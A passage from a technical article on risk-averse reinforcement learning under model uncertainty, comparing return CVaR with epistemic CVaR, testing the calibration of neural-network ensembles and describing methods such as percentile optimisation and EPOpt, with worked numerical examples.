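On Hopper, the adversarial version had a slightly lower return under the original physics and performed better when the physics changed, as expected of a robust method. The Walker result is harder to interpret because the adversarial version gained almost 900 points with the physics unchanged. Caution alone should not raise the average return in the training environment, so the unlucky trajectories were probably also better training data. This may also explain some of the advantage under changed physics.

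The method did worse under extreme changes, such as a very heavy cart. Foffano and colleagues suspect this is because it trains on trajectories that are plausible under the learned dynamics, and extreme physics is not. When they gave the rivals that use no dynamics model twice as much data, one of them, M2TD3, overtook their method on Walker under changed physics. M2TD3 trains against the worst dynamics in a range set in advance. Foffano and colleagues' method took nearly four days to train on a data-centre GPU, compared with half an hour on a laptop for PPO.

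### Deterministic models leave nothing to reweight

Suppose a simulator has no randomness and the wrong friction coefficient. A fixed deterministic policy always produces the same trajectory in it. The weights must average 1, so this trajectory has weight 1, and the return CVaR equals the simulated return at every level $\alpha$. Making $\alpha$ smaller therefore doesn't protect against the friction error, however large it is.

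A model can also become deterministic by accident when there is little data. Suppose the only evidence about the gambler's 100-round bet is three wins in three rounds. The observed frequency gives $p = 1$, so the model predicts a win every time and the return CVaR is +100, which indicates no risk. A uniform prior with the same evidence gives a Beta(4, 1) posterior. Over the worst tenth of that posterior, $p$ averages 0.45, so the epistemic CVaR is about −10.

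This also complicates the robot results. The physics in those five tasks is deterministic, so if the model were exact, the adversary could not change the states once the starting state and actions were fixed. It can change them because the diffusion model is imprecise. The method's robustness may therefore come partly from the model's errors, which makes the results weaker evidence for return CVaR than they first appear.

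### Outcomes that the model has missed

The adversary cannot raise a probability of zero, a restriction that Osogami includes in the definition. It can raise a small probability only by a limited amount. At $\alpha = 0.1$, if the model gives an outcome a probability of 0.01, the adversary can raise it to at most 0.1. If the true probability is 0.3, no permitted reweighting can match it.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a simulated hospital triage task. The most harmful mistake is to send home a patient with sepsis, and some septic patients have unusual symptoms that, in the training data, occur mostly in healthy people. The researchers varied the number of these unusual patients in the training data from 0 to 120. A network trained to minimise the worst tenth of its losses avoided the catastrophic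 mistakes whenever the data included any of them, but failed in the same way as an ordinary network when the data included none.

Smoothing the probabilities helps. After eight drives without a crash, the observed crash frequency is 0, but a uniform prior gives a crash probability of 1/10, which a budget of 10 can raise to 1. Smoothing only works for outcomes listed in advance, and the protection comes from the prior, which restores some doubt about the model to the estimate before CVaR is applied.

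### Caution goes where the noise is

The budget $1/\alpha$ depends on the chosen level, not on the amount of data. In the 100-round bet, an estimate of $p = 0.6$ gives a return CVaR of +2.7 whether it comes from ten observations or ten thousand. Epistemic CVaR rises with more data, from −33.8 under a Beta(6, 4) posterior to about +18 under Beta(6000, 4000).

The adversary uses its budget where the model is random and the outcome strongly affects the return, which need not be where the model is unreliable. Suppose the farmer has a thousand seasons of records for an old pesticide, which brings a profit of either 0 or 20 with equal probability, depending on the weather. A new pesticide has brought a profit of 9 in each of three trial seasons, so the model predicts 9 with certainty. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can make the bad weather certain, which gives the old pesticide a return CVaR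 of 0. It cannot change the new pesticide's profit, so that return CVaR is 9. A farmer who uses return CVaR to guard against model error will therefore switch to the new pesticide, even though its model is based on only three seasons.

Osogami also found a single $\alpha$ inflexible. A small value makes the adversary ignore good outcomes, while a large one may not let it make bad outcomes likely enough. Osogami therefore replaces the cap with a curve that can treat good and bad outcomes differently. This gives finer control over caution, but the curve does not depend on the amount of data either.

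### Small errors in rare events

Return CVaR can even make a model error matter more. Suppose an episode returns 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. If $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes contains every failure, and failures make up a share $p/\alpha$ of it. The rest are successes, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = 1 - \frac{p}{\alpha} \qquad (p \le \alpha).$$

An error of $e$ in $p$ moves the expected return by $e$ and the return CVaR by $e/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$ that is a factor of 20. Suppose the model estimates $p = 0.01$ and the truth is 0.03:

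| | Model, $p = 0.01$ | Truth, $p = 0.03$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| CVaR at level 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a safe alternative returns 0.6 for certain, a planner that maximises CVaR in the model rejects it, although the true CVaR of the risky option is only 0.4. Errors of this size are fairly common, since about 19% of 100-episode datasets contain at most one failure when the true failure probability is 0.03. Estimating this CVaR takes 400 times as many episodes as estimating the mean to the same precision, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes.

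Löhr and colleagues likewise warn that CVaR in general is most sensitive in the tail, where estimates tend to be least accurate. Planning makes this worse because the search already favours policies that benefit from model errors, and CVaR multiplies those policies' apparent advantage by up to $1/\alpha$.

### A road with few recorded crashes

Löhr and colleagues tested these weaknesses in a small driving task. A car on an 11 × 13 grid can take a direct road through three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, or a longer detour. The direct road returns 32 without a crash and about −11 on average with one. The car crashes on 27% of drives along this road, so the expected return is 20.4. The detour always returns 14. The direct road is better on average but much worse in the tail.

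The planner never sees these crash probabilities. It gets a fixed dataset with 1,000 observations of every ordinary cell and $k$ observations of every hazard cell, with $k$ between 1 and 50. The researchers compared three agents:

- The first maximises expected return, using the observed crash frequencies.
- The second maximises return CVaR at level 0.1, using the same frequencies.
- The third replaces each frequency with a credal set, a range of crash probabilities that are all reasonably compatible with the data. It then optimises CVaR against the worst probabilities in these ranges.

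The credal agent is similar to layered CVaR, but it uses the worst model in a set, whereas layered CVaR averages over the worst fraction of a posterior. If the data contain no crash, the credal agent's upper limit for a cell's crash probability is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

The agent with return CVaR drove into the hazard while there was little data about it. Löhr and colleagues write that the agent "perceives no tail" when the data contain no crash. Given the returns above, it takes the direct road whenever it estimates the total crash probability to be below about 4%. The chance that three particular hazard cells all show no crash is $0.9^{3k}$, which is 73% at $k = 1$, 28% at $k = 4$ and 8% at $k = 8$. The road is also two cells wide, so the planner can choose whichever lane looks safer, which gives it more chances to be misled.

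With enough data, the same agent detected the danger and took the detour. The agent that maximised expected return mostly kept to the road and crashed on about 27% of drives, because it accepts the known risk. The credal agent never crashed at any $k$, over 150 simulated datasets with 1,000 drives each.

The researchers repeated the test on a map with 8,126 free cells, where a twelve-row belt of hazard cells lies across the direct route. Each hazard cell has a 1.2% crash probability, so the shortest crossing has a crash probability of about 13.5%.

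| Observations per hazard cell | Expected return | Return CVaR | Credal set with CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 67 | about 13% of drives crash | about 13% of drives crash | no crashes |
| 90 | about 13% | crosses the belt in 73% of datasets | no crashes |
| 167 to 400 | about 13% | safe | no crashes |

Even though the belt contains 329 cells, 67 observations of each are not enough, probably because the planner searches for paths that look safe. After 67 observations, a hazard cell still has a 45% chance of showing no crash. The belt is roughly 27 cells wide and the car can move diagonally, so the planner can often find a path through cells with no observed crashes. More hazard cells provide more data, but they also give the planner more errors to choose from.

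The experiment favours the credal agent in two ways. First, the detour is very well explored, with 1,000 observations per cell on the small map and 10,000 on the large one. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's uncertainty about ordinary cells adds up along the detour, so it needs this much data to prefer the detour. Second, every hazard is real, so the experiment does not measure what the agent loses by avoiding harmless cells. If the hazard cells on the small map were harmless, the agent would still avoid them for dozens of observations and collect 14 per drive instead of the available 32.

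### Which model errors return CVaR covers

The equivalence with a budgeted adversary leads to a precise condition. Fix a policy and compare the probability of each trajectory in the true environment with its probability in the model. Suppose that the true probability is never more than $c$ times the model's. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[G] \;\ge\; \mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{model}}_{1/c}(G), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{true}}_{\beta}(G) \;\ge\; \mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{model}}_{\beta/c}(G).$$

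The first inequality holds because an adversary with a budget of $c$ could build the true environment. The second holds because the true CVaR at level $\beta$ adds another reweighting of up to $1/\beta$, so the combined reweighting is at most $c/\beta$.

The inequalities bound different quantities. In the example with rare failures, the true failure probability is three times the estimate, so $c = 3$. The model's CVaR at 0.05 was 0.8, which is a valid lower bound on the true expected return of 0.97 but twice the true CVaR. To bound the true CVaR at 0.05, a planner has to compute the model's CVaR at $0.05/3$, or about 0.017. That gives $1 - 0.01/0.0167 = 0.4$, exactly the true value.

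Return CVaR therefore covers moderate errors in the probabilities of outcomes that the model already includes. If a model puts the chance of a breakdown at 5% and the true chance is 20%, then $c = 4$, which is within the budget of 10 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The planner does not need to know which probability is wrong, as long as the ratio for the whole trajectory stays within the budget.

Long episodes use up that budget quickly when the same error recurs. Suppose the gambler believes that $p = 0.6$ and the truth is 0.5. Each loss is then 1.25 times as likely as the model predicts. Ten losses in a row give a ratio of $1.25^{10} = 9.3$, just within the budget, and an eleventh raises it to 11.6, which exceeds the budget. Over a hundred rounds, the ratio can reach about 5 billion.

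The condition is stricter than necessary because it has to hold even for the least likely trajectory. In the bet, the lower bound fails only after about 74 rounds, when the model's return CVaR rises above the true expected return of 0. A smaller $\alpha$ only postpones the failure. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the gambler would narrowly refuse 100 rounds. A thousand rounds have an expected return of 200 in the model and a standard deviation of 31, so the gambler would refuse them only if $\alpha$ were below one in a billion.

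Using the condition requires knowing how large $c$ could be. In the driving task, the true crash probability is 0.1, but the observed frequency is often zero, in which case no finite $c$ exists. The credal ranges show that a crash probability of 0.1 is still plausible, but they depend on the number of observations, which return CVaR does not use.

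## Building the posterior or ensemble that the risk measure relies on

Epistemic, pooled and layered CVaR account for the amount of data only through the posterior, or the ensemble used in its place. If every model in that posterior or ensemble makes the same mistake, none of these objectives protects against it. The most rigorous ways to build one work only for small or well-understood problems. For other problems, the usual fallback is an ensemble of neural networks.

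### Counts, rates and simulator settings

Dirichlet counts suit problems with a modest number of states. The proportions of the counts determine the noise, which is the randomness of the next state within one sampled model. The total of the counts determines the doubt, which is how much the sampled models differ from one another.

The starting parameters matter when many next states are possible. Suppose a grid has 1,000 cells, each with a starting parameter of 1, and ten recorded moves all led to the same cell. The posterior gives that cell an average probability of 11/1,010, or about 1%. With starting parameters of 0.001, the average probability is about 91%. A modeller can also rule out impossible moves, such as jumps across the grid.

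With separate counts, observations in one cell also provide no information about the others. A parametric family avoids this by sharing a few unknowns across cells. If a robot slips with the same unknown probability everywhere, 1,000 steps spread over 100 cells give 1,000 observations of that probability instead of ten per cell. Its posterior is about ten times narrower than a separate posterior for each cell would be. If one cell is icy, though, the narrow posterior will be wrong for that cell.

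Customer demand is a common example. *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2023) plans restocking for a warehouse with five products, where demand follows Poisson distributions with unknown rates. A Gamma prior is convenient for a Poisson rate because it is conjugate, meaning that the posterior is also a Gamma distribution. Updating adds the total demand to the first parameter and the number of days to the second. For example, a Gamma(2, 0.1) prior and ten days with a total demand of 200 give a Gamma(202, 10.1) posterior, with mean 20 and standard deviation 1.4. This standard deviation measures doubt about the rate, while the noise, which is the day-to-day variation in demand at a rate of 20, has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5.

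The Poisson family is convenient because the rate alone determines the noise, but that also makes it risky. If the variance of daily demand is 60 instead of 20, the model understates both the noise and the doubt about the rate, because each day's data is less informative than the model assumes. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses other conjugate pairs for unknown rewards, with a normal prior for normal rewards and a Beta prior for rewards of 0 or 1.

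When a physics simulator exists, the unknowns are its settings, such as friction and mass. The spread of plausible settings is the doubt, and any random disturbances inside the simulator are the noise. To update the distribution, a modeller can draw a thousand settings, replay the recorded actions under each, and weight each setting by how well it predicts the recorded states. EPOpt, a method for training one policy on many simulators, updates its distribution in a similar way. A deterministic simulator never matches real data exactly, so the weights depend on an assumed size for the measurement noise. If that size is too small, one setting soon gets nearly all the weight. A setting that beats another by 0.01 in log-likelihood per step gets about 22,000 times as much weight after 1,000 steps, even if every setting is slightly wrong.

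### Ensembles of neural networks

Each network in an ensemble usually learns its mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for the next state $y$ by minimising

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a fixed $\mu$, the best $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error on similar inputs. Each network therefore estimates the noise from its own errors. If five networks predict positions of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, each with variance 0.04, the estimated noise variance is 0.04, and the variance due to uncertainty about the model is the variance of the five predictions, 0.02.

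Many methods train seven networks and keep the five with the lowest error on held-out data. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) traced this practice to an earlier algorithm, MBPO, whose paper gave no reason for it. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) does the same and treats the five selected networks as a posterior with equal weights. *MOBODY* (2025) still uses seven. Larger ensembles are now practical, and *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 networks with equal initial weights, which the method can later change.

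### From doubt about one step to doubt about value

Epistemic CVaR needs the spread of the expected return across models, not the spread of their next-state predictions. The direct way to estimate it is to draw many models, evaluate the policy in each and compare the results. Repeating this as the policy changes during training takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for a recursion. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) introduced one that gives an upper bound on the variance. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, derived a version that gives the variance itself.

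Let $V_M(s)$ be the policy's expected return from state $s$ in model $M$, $\bar V(s)$ its average over the posterior, and $\bar M$ the posterior-mean model. The variance $U(s)$ of $V_M(s)$ over the posterior satisfies

$$U(s)=\gamma^2u(s)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\bar M}[U(s')],$$

$$u(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim\bar M}\big[\bar V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_M\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim M}\big[V_M(s')\big]\Big].$$

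The first term of $u$ is the total variance of the next state's value under the mean model, and the second removes the average noise. The recursion sums $u$ along the trajectories that the mean model predicts.

A small example with the numbers from the paper's toy example shows the effect of the correction. An episode moves from a first state to a second with probability 0.7 or 0.6, and otherwise ends with zero return. The second state has a value of 50 or 40. If the four combinations are equally likely, the first state's value is 35, 28, 30 or 24, with a variance of 15.7. The earlier bound gives 21.3, which is 36% too high, because it multiplies the second state's variance of 25 by 0.65, the average probability of reaching it. Scaling a value by 0.65 scales its variance by roughly 0.65 squared. The exact equation corrects for this with a small negative $u$ at the first state.

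The variance alone does not determine the CVaR. The mean of the four values is 29.25, so the normal formula gives an epistemic CVaR of 22.3 at $\alpha = 0.1$, which is lower than 24, the value in the worst model. In *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) learn quantiles of the posterior over the expected return, from which a planner can compute CVaR without assuming that the posterior is normal.

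Both methods assume that uncertainty about different state-action pairs is independent and that an episode never visits a state twice. Adding the time step to the state satisfies the second assumption, which is why Luis and colleagues call it unrestrictive, but all the copies of a state then share one unknown probability, which violates the first. In the 100-round bet with a Beta(6, 4) posterior, the recursion adds $4\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$ per round and gives a variance of 8.7 instead of 872.7, as if the model were redrawn in every round. The older "upper bound" has the same flaw. When the same unknown affects an episode many times, evaluating the policy in whole sampled models is safer.

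The main experiment with the exact equation tests exploration, so the agent adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of subtracting a margin for it. In DeepSea, a grid where the only large reward is in the far corner, the agent with the exact variance found the reward sooner and missed it less often than the agent with the older bound. The exact-variance agent also did best in a maze of seven rooms, where states repeat and the theory no longer applies exactly.

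For cautious planning with neural networks, Luis and colleagues replaced the one-step term with the disagreement between value networks, because the original term was often around 0.001 and hard to learn from. Their method averaged 70.2 points on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Their own version of MOPO, which penalises uncertainty about each step, scored 66.8, and the best method they listed scored 79.3. Propagating uncertainty through to value gave only a modest gain here, and the comparison did not include the exact equation.

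### A prior that excludes the truth

Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior probability of zero. In the warehouse problem, the allowed demand rates are the whole numbers from 5 to 35. The true rates lie between 10 and 30, so the restriction does no harm. But suppose the true rate is 45 and total demand over ten days is 450. The posterior then puts about 95% of its probability on 35, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and more data makes it narrower.

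Epistemic CVaR does not help, because even the worst tenth of this posterior contains only rates close to 35 or below. Two signs reveal the problem. The posterior is concentrated at the edge of its range, and new data would fall outside the model's predictions too often, with demand exceeding the 95th percentile on almost half of the days.

### Shared errors that end up in the noise estimate

Networks with the same architecture and training data can share an error. Suppose a robot moves exactly 0.1 metres at every step, and five heavily regularised networks all predict that it stays still. Their disagreement is zero, and the variance that best fits their errors is 0.01 square metres, so the ensemble models a systematic error entirely as noise. After 100 steps the robot is 10 metres from the predicted position, but the predicted standard deviation is only 1 metre because the model treats the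 errors as independent. Pooled CVaR therefore accounts for a small part of the error, and epistemic CVaR accounts for none of it.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, showed this failure with an ensemble of ten networks on a one-dimensional curve. Where the curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise, the networks missed its shape in the same way, so they disagreed little and overestimated the noise.

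Ensembles also miss part of the epistemic uncertainty. Their members usually differ only in random initial weights and the order of the training data, so their spread doesn't measure how predictions would change with a different dataset. To measure that, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied more across these 200 networks than the ensemble's spread indicated. Training each member on a random resample of the data still gave too low an estimate. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds.

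Lu and colleagues' results suggest the same confusion in robot models. Their simulated robots have deterministic physics, so the correct noise estimate is zero. They trained ensembles on one dataset and tested them on data from other policies. The largest noise estimate among the ensemble members had a rank correlation with the true prediction error of 0.78 for the HalfCheetah robot and 0.71 for Hopper. The noise estimate is therefore a useful warning of model error, but a planner that sets separate levels of caution for noise and for doubt about the model would count that error as noise.

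### A robot ensemble that disagrees too little

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the dynamics ensemble released with *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), whose method subtracts the ensemble's disagreement from the reward when training policies for a four-legged robot. The disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but it was far too small relative to them. If errors are normal and the predicted spread is right, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. Only 16% did after one step, and 4.6% after 100.

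The five members share 89% of their parameters. Each also receives the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, so their errors cannot diverge. When Singh instead fed each member its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%. In models that Singh trained, using fully independent networks narrowed the gap between error and spread by a factor of 1.8.

The noise estimate failed for a different reason. The released code draws a random sample from each predicted normal distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true value. On average this loss is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma=0$ however noisy the environment is. On artificial data with known noise, the estimated standard deviation was 22 times too small, while the usual likelihood loss recovered the true standard deviation almost exactly. The tests cover one robot and one dataset, and Singh trained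 no policies, so the effect on the robot's behaviour is unknown. But the spread matters directly for CVaR, because a smaller spread gives a smaller margin.

### Seven members and the worst tenth

Suppose an ensemble has seven members with equal weights, and a policy's expected returns in them are $v_1\le v_2\le\dots\le v_7$. Each member has a probability of 1/7, about 0.143, so the VaR is $v_1$ at every level up to 0.143. Hence

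$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{1}{0.1}\int_0^{0.1}v_1\,du=v_1 .$$

With $N$ equally weighted ensemble members, the epistemic CVaR at any level $\alpha \le 1/N$ is the worst member's value. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.01 therefore has no effect when the ensemble has 20 or fewer members.

The worst of seven draws is also a poor estimate of the posterior's worst tenth. The table is based on the assumption that the members are independent draws from a posterior in which the policy's value is normally distributed.

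| Members | What the CVaR at 0.1 averages | Average margin, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | the worst member | 1.16 |
| 7 | the worst member | 1.35 |
| 20 | the worst two | 1.64 |
| 100 | the worst ten | 1.73 |
| Whole posterior | the worst tenth | 1.755 |

With seven members, the margin is on average 23% too small and varies a lot between ensembles, with a standard deviation of 0.63 compared with about 0.19 for 100 members. Adding members reduces both problems but doesn't remove an error that all the members share.

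In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) compared ensemble sizes on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. Average scores were 80.1 with 100 members, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5. Their policies maximise the average return over models, so small ensembles can lower scores even without a CVaR. However, they tuned the other settings for 100 members, which probably exaggerates the difference. Lu and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 15 members and found that the best size varied with the robot, the dataset and the measure of uncertainty.

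### Checks to run before optimising a policy

A practitioner can start by checking coverage on held-out transitions, preferably from whole held-out episodes, because neighbouring steps are too similar to count as new data. The predicted variance is the sum of the noise variance and the variance from model uncertainty. If errors are normal, about 68% of outcomes should fall within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean, and 95% within two. Repeating the check at longer horizons shows whether the spread grows as fast as the error. Singh found that scoring on training episodes made the error at 100 steps look about a third smaller relative to the spread.

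If coverage is too low, a modeller can multiply the spread by a correction factor for each horizon. Singh fitted such factors on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth. The factors restored coverage within one standard deviation, but at 100 steps only 84% of outcomes fell within two standard deviations. Three times as many outcomes as expected still fell outside that range, so a CVaR calculated with the normal formula would still be too optimistic.

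Good coverage does not show that the split between noise and doubt is right, because too much of one can hide too little of the other. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test of epistemic uncertainty for classifiers. Among inputs with the same spread of predicted probabilities, the average squared distance between those predictions and the true frequency should equal the variance of the predictions. Since

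$$\mathbb{E}[(q-\phi)^2]=(q-\bar\phi)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$$

for a true frequency $q$ and predictions $\phi$ with mean $\bar\phi$, this holds exactly when the mean prediction equals the frequency. Five identical networks can pass, so the test cannot establish that the spread is wide enough for a CVaR.

Withholding data is a more direct test. The modeller removes every record of one action or one region, retrains the ensemble and measures the disagreement there. Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble on a two-option gamble with data about only one option, and disagreement was about ten times larger for the other option. If only the noise estimate rises, or nothing changes, the ensemble's disagreement does not capture the uncertainty caused by missing data. The modeller can also retrain on half of the data and compare the result with the full-data ensemble. Doubling independent data should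 reduce the standard deviation due to model uncertainty by roughly 30% and leave the noise estimate about the same.

States that an optimised policy reaches are a harder test of the ensemble than withheld records, because optimisation may steer the policy towards the model's errors. Lu and colleagues collected such states by training policies without a penalty and keeping the policies whose simulated returns were most inflated. On these states, the rank correlation between the ensemble's total spread and its true error was 0.61 for HalfCheetah, compared with 0.82 on records from other policies. For Hopper, it stayed at 0.79.

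For an explicit posterior, the modeller should also vary the prior. In the 100-round bet, the normal formula gives these epistemic CVaRs at level 0.1:

| Prior on the win probability | After 5 wins and 3 losses | After 50 wins and 30 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | −31.8 | +5.7 |
| Centred on a fair bet, Beta(5, 5) | −28.9 | +4.3 |
| Optimistic, Beta(8, 2) | +8.4 | +11.3 |

After eight rounds, whether the gambler accepts depends on the prior, but after eighty all three priors lead to the same decision. The prior centred on a fair bet lowers the expected return but raises the early CVaR because it makes the posterior narrower, so a prior that looks sceptical can make the gambler less cautious. An ensemble has no explicit prior, but its architecture, regularisation and initial weights influence its predictions where data is scarce. If a moderate change to any of these changes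 which policy has the best CVaR, the data is not enough to determine the choice.

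## Optimising a CVaR over models

Once we have a posterior or an ensemble, we need to find the policy with the best epistemic CVaR. This objective suits a decision maker for whom luck averages out but model error does not. One example is a women's clothing retailer described in *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007). It mails catalogues to 1.7 million customers, so the luck of any one of them hardly matters, but an error in the estimated response to a catalogue affects the whole mailing. Mannor drew 250 samples of 657,000 observations each from the retailer's records and estimated the average value of a customer from each sample. The estimates mostly lay between $24 and $31, with a standard deviation of $2, so some uncertainty remained even with that much data.

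### Percentile optimisation

Write $V_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in model $M$. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, look for the policy with the highest return guarantee that holds in most models:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_M\big(V_M(\pi)\ge y\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, $y$ is the expected return that the policy reaches with 90% posterior probability. This is a VaR over models, which is related to epistemic CVaR and predates it.

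The problem is easy when the transition probabilities are known and the uncertain rewards have a joint normal distribution. Let $x$ list the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. The expected return is then $x^\top R$, which is linear in the rewards $R$. If $R$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Theta$, the expected return is also normal, and

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = x^\top\mu + z_\alpha\sqrt{x^\top\Theta x},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = x^\top\mu - \frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}\sqrt{x^\top\Theta x}.$$

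The possible values of $x$ satisfy linear constraints, so maximising either expression is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. For the VaR, this requires $\alpha$ to be at most one half. Without the square-root term, either problem is the ordinary planning problem.

Mannor illustrates the effect with a machine that wears out over 50 states. Most repairs have an estimated average cost of 130, with a variance of 1, while one option has an estimated average cost of 100, with a variance of 800. A planner who compares only the estimates prefers the second. But there is a 10% chance that its true average cost is above 136, and the equivalent figure for an ordinary repair is 131, so a planner who cares about the worst tenth of models may prefer an ordinary repair.

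Delage and Mannor proved that percentile optimisation is NP-hard for general uncertainty about rewards or transitions. Mannor notes that this is true even when the transitions are known. For uncertain transitions with Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor offer an approximation that maximises the posterior average of the expected return, with second-order terms to account for the return not being linear in the transition probabilities. In 2007, solvers could handle problems with about 1,000 states. The resulting policy is close to the best percentile policy if every relevant state and action has enough observations, because the average and the percentile are close when the posterior is narrow. The approximation therefore helps least when data is scarce.

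### Why CVaR is easier than a percentile

A VaR over models is hard to optimise because mixing two policies can give a lower VaR than either has alone. Suppose three models are equally likely. Policy A has expected returns of 0, 3 and 3 in them, and policy B has 3, 3 and 0. At $\alpha = 0.5$, each policy has a VaR of 3, because only one model in three gives a lower expected return. A policy that chooses between A and B with a coin flip has expected returns of 1.5, 3 and 1.5, so its VaR is 1.5. An algorithm that improves a policy in small steps can therefore get stuck. The CVaR, by contrast, is 1 for either policy alone and rises to 1.5 for the mixture.

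In *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, Chen and Bowling turn this into an algorithm that only needs to sample models from the posterior. For their "k-of-N" objective, the algorithm draws $N$ models, ranks them by the policy's expected return, and picks one at random from the worst $k$. It improves the policy using that model, then repeats with new draws. As $N$ grows with $k/N$ fixed, the objective approaches the epistemic CVaR at level $k/N$.

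The size of $N$ matters as well as the ratio. The worst of five models belongs to the worst fifth of the posterior only 67% of the time, since $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.67$. For a random pick from the worst ten of fifty, the figure is about 89%. Chen and Bowling compared the two choices in a simplified insulin-dosing problem with nine states, three actions and three meals a day, where an unknown sensitivity to insulin affected all the transition probabilities together. They tested the policies on more than 10,000 sampled models. The 10-of-50 policy gave up more return in favourable models than the 1-of-5 policy and did slightly better in the lowest fifth. A policy optimised for the posterior-mean model did worse at almost every percentile than one trained for the average over models, so replacing the posterior with its mean lowered returns even though neither policy was risk-averse.

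The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions but exponential in the number of steps, because the best policy depends on the history. If a patient's glucose has barely reacted to the first two doses, the patient is probably insensitive to insulin, and the third dose should reflect this. A planner can store a decision for every history over three steps, but not over a thousand. Most methods for larger problems therefore use a policy that depends only on the current state, which loses the benefit of learning within an episode.

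### Bayesian epistemic CVaR

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis define the CVaR over a belief $\xi$, their name for the posterior, as

$$C_\alpha(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\xi}\big[V_M(\pi)\;\big|\;V_M(\pi)\le \nu_\alpha\big],$$

where $\nu_\alpha$ is the VaR of the expected return over models. Anyone who implements this should start from the conditional expectation. The integral printed below it in the paper runs over the models with returns above the threshold and lacks the factor $1/\alpha$.

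They tested the objective on an option-pricing task with continuous states, using Gaussian processes as the posterior over rewards and transitions. The policy trained for epistemic CVaR came out "overly cautious", by their own description. The same experiment also included agents with an exponential utility,

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\xi}\big[e^{\beta V_M(\pi)}\big],$$

in which a more negative $\beta$ means more caution. The agent with $\beta = -0.001$ was also overly cautious, yet those with −0.01 and −0.1 behaved like an ordinary risk-neutral agent. That is the wrong way round, and it suggests that noise in training affected the policies at least as much as the objective did. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis themselves list the variance and slowness of their gradient method as the main obstacles, because each sampled model is expensive and needs several simulated episodes. The experiment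 says little about whether epistemic CVaR itself is too cautious.

In their 2020 version, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis optimise only the exponential utility and use CVaR to measure the returns, but their comparison of methods on a chain of states, where the agent can fall back to the start, is still useful. When the environment stayed fixed, all the methods learned the same behaviour because experience removed the uncertainty about it. When the agent entered a different, unidentified environment in each episode, only the method that was cautious across models found a good risk-averse policy.

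### EPOpt, step by step

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) scaled the idea up to neural-network policies for simulated robots. It treats the physics simulator's settings for torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia as uncertain. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the torso mass has a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, truncated at 3 and 9.

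1. Draw 240 simulators from the current distribution.
2. Run the policy for one episode of up to 1,000 steps in each.
3. Keep the episodes with the lowest returns. At $\alpha = 0.1$, these are the worst 24.
4. Update the policy to increase the return on those episodes, using TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update.
5. After many such updates, run the policy on the target system, reweight the simulator settings using the recorded data, and fit a new distribution to them. Then start again.

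Two details of the fourth step were important. Starting at a small $\alpha$ made learning unstable, because a policy trained only on its failures doesn't learn which actions succeed. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all 240 episodes for the first 100 iterations and switched to the worst ones for the next 100. They also subtracted a baseline, a prediction of the return fitted only to the retained episodes. Without it, performance dropped soon after the switch.

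Policies trained on a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly. The policy trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ moved well at every mass from 3 to 9. The table gives Hopper's returns over a grid of simulator settings.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
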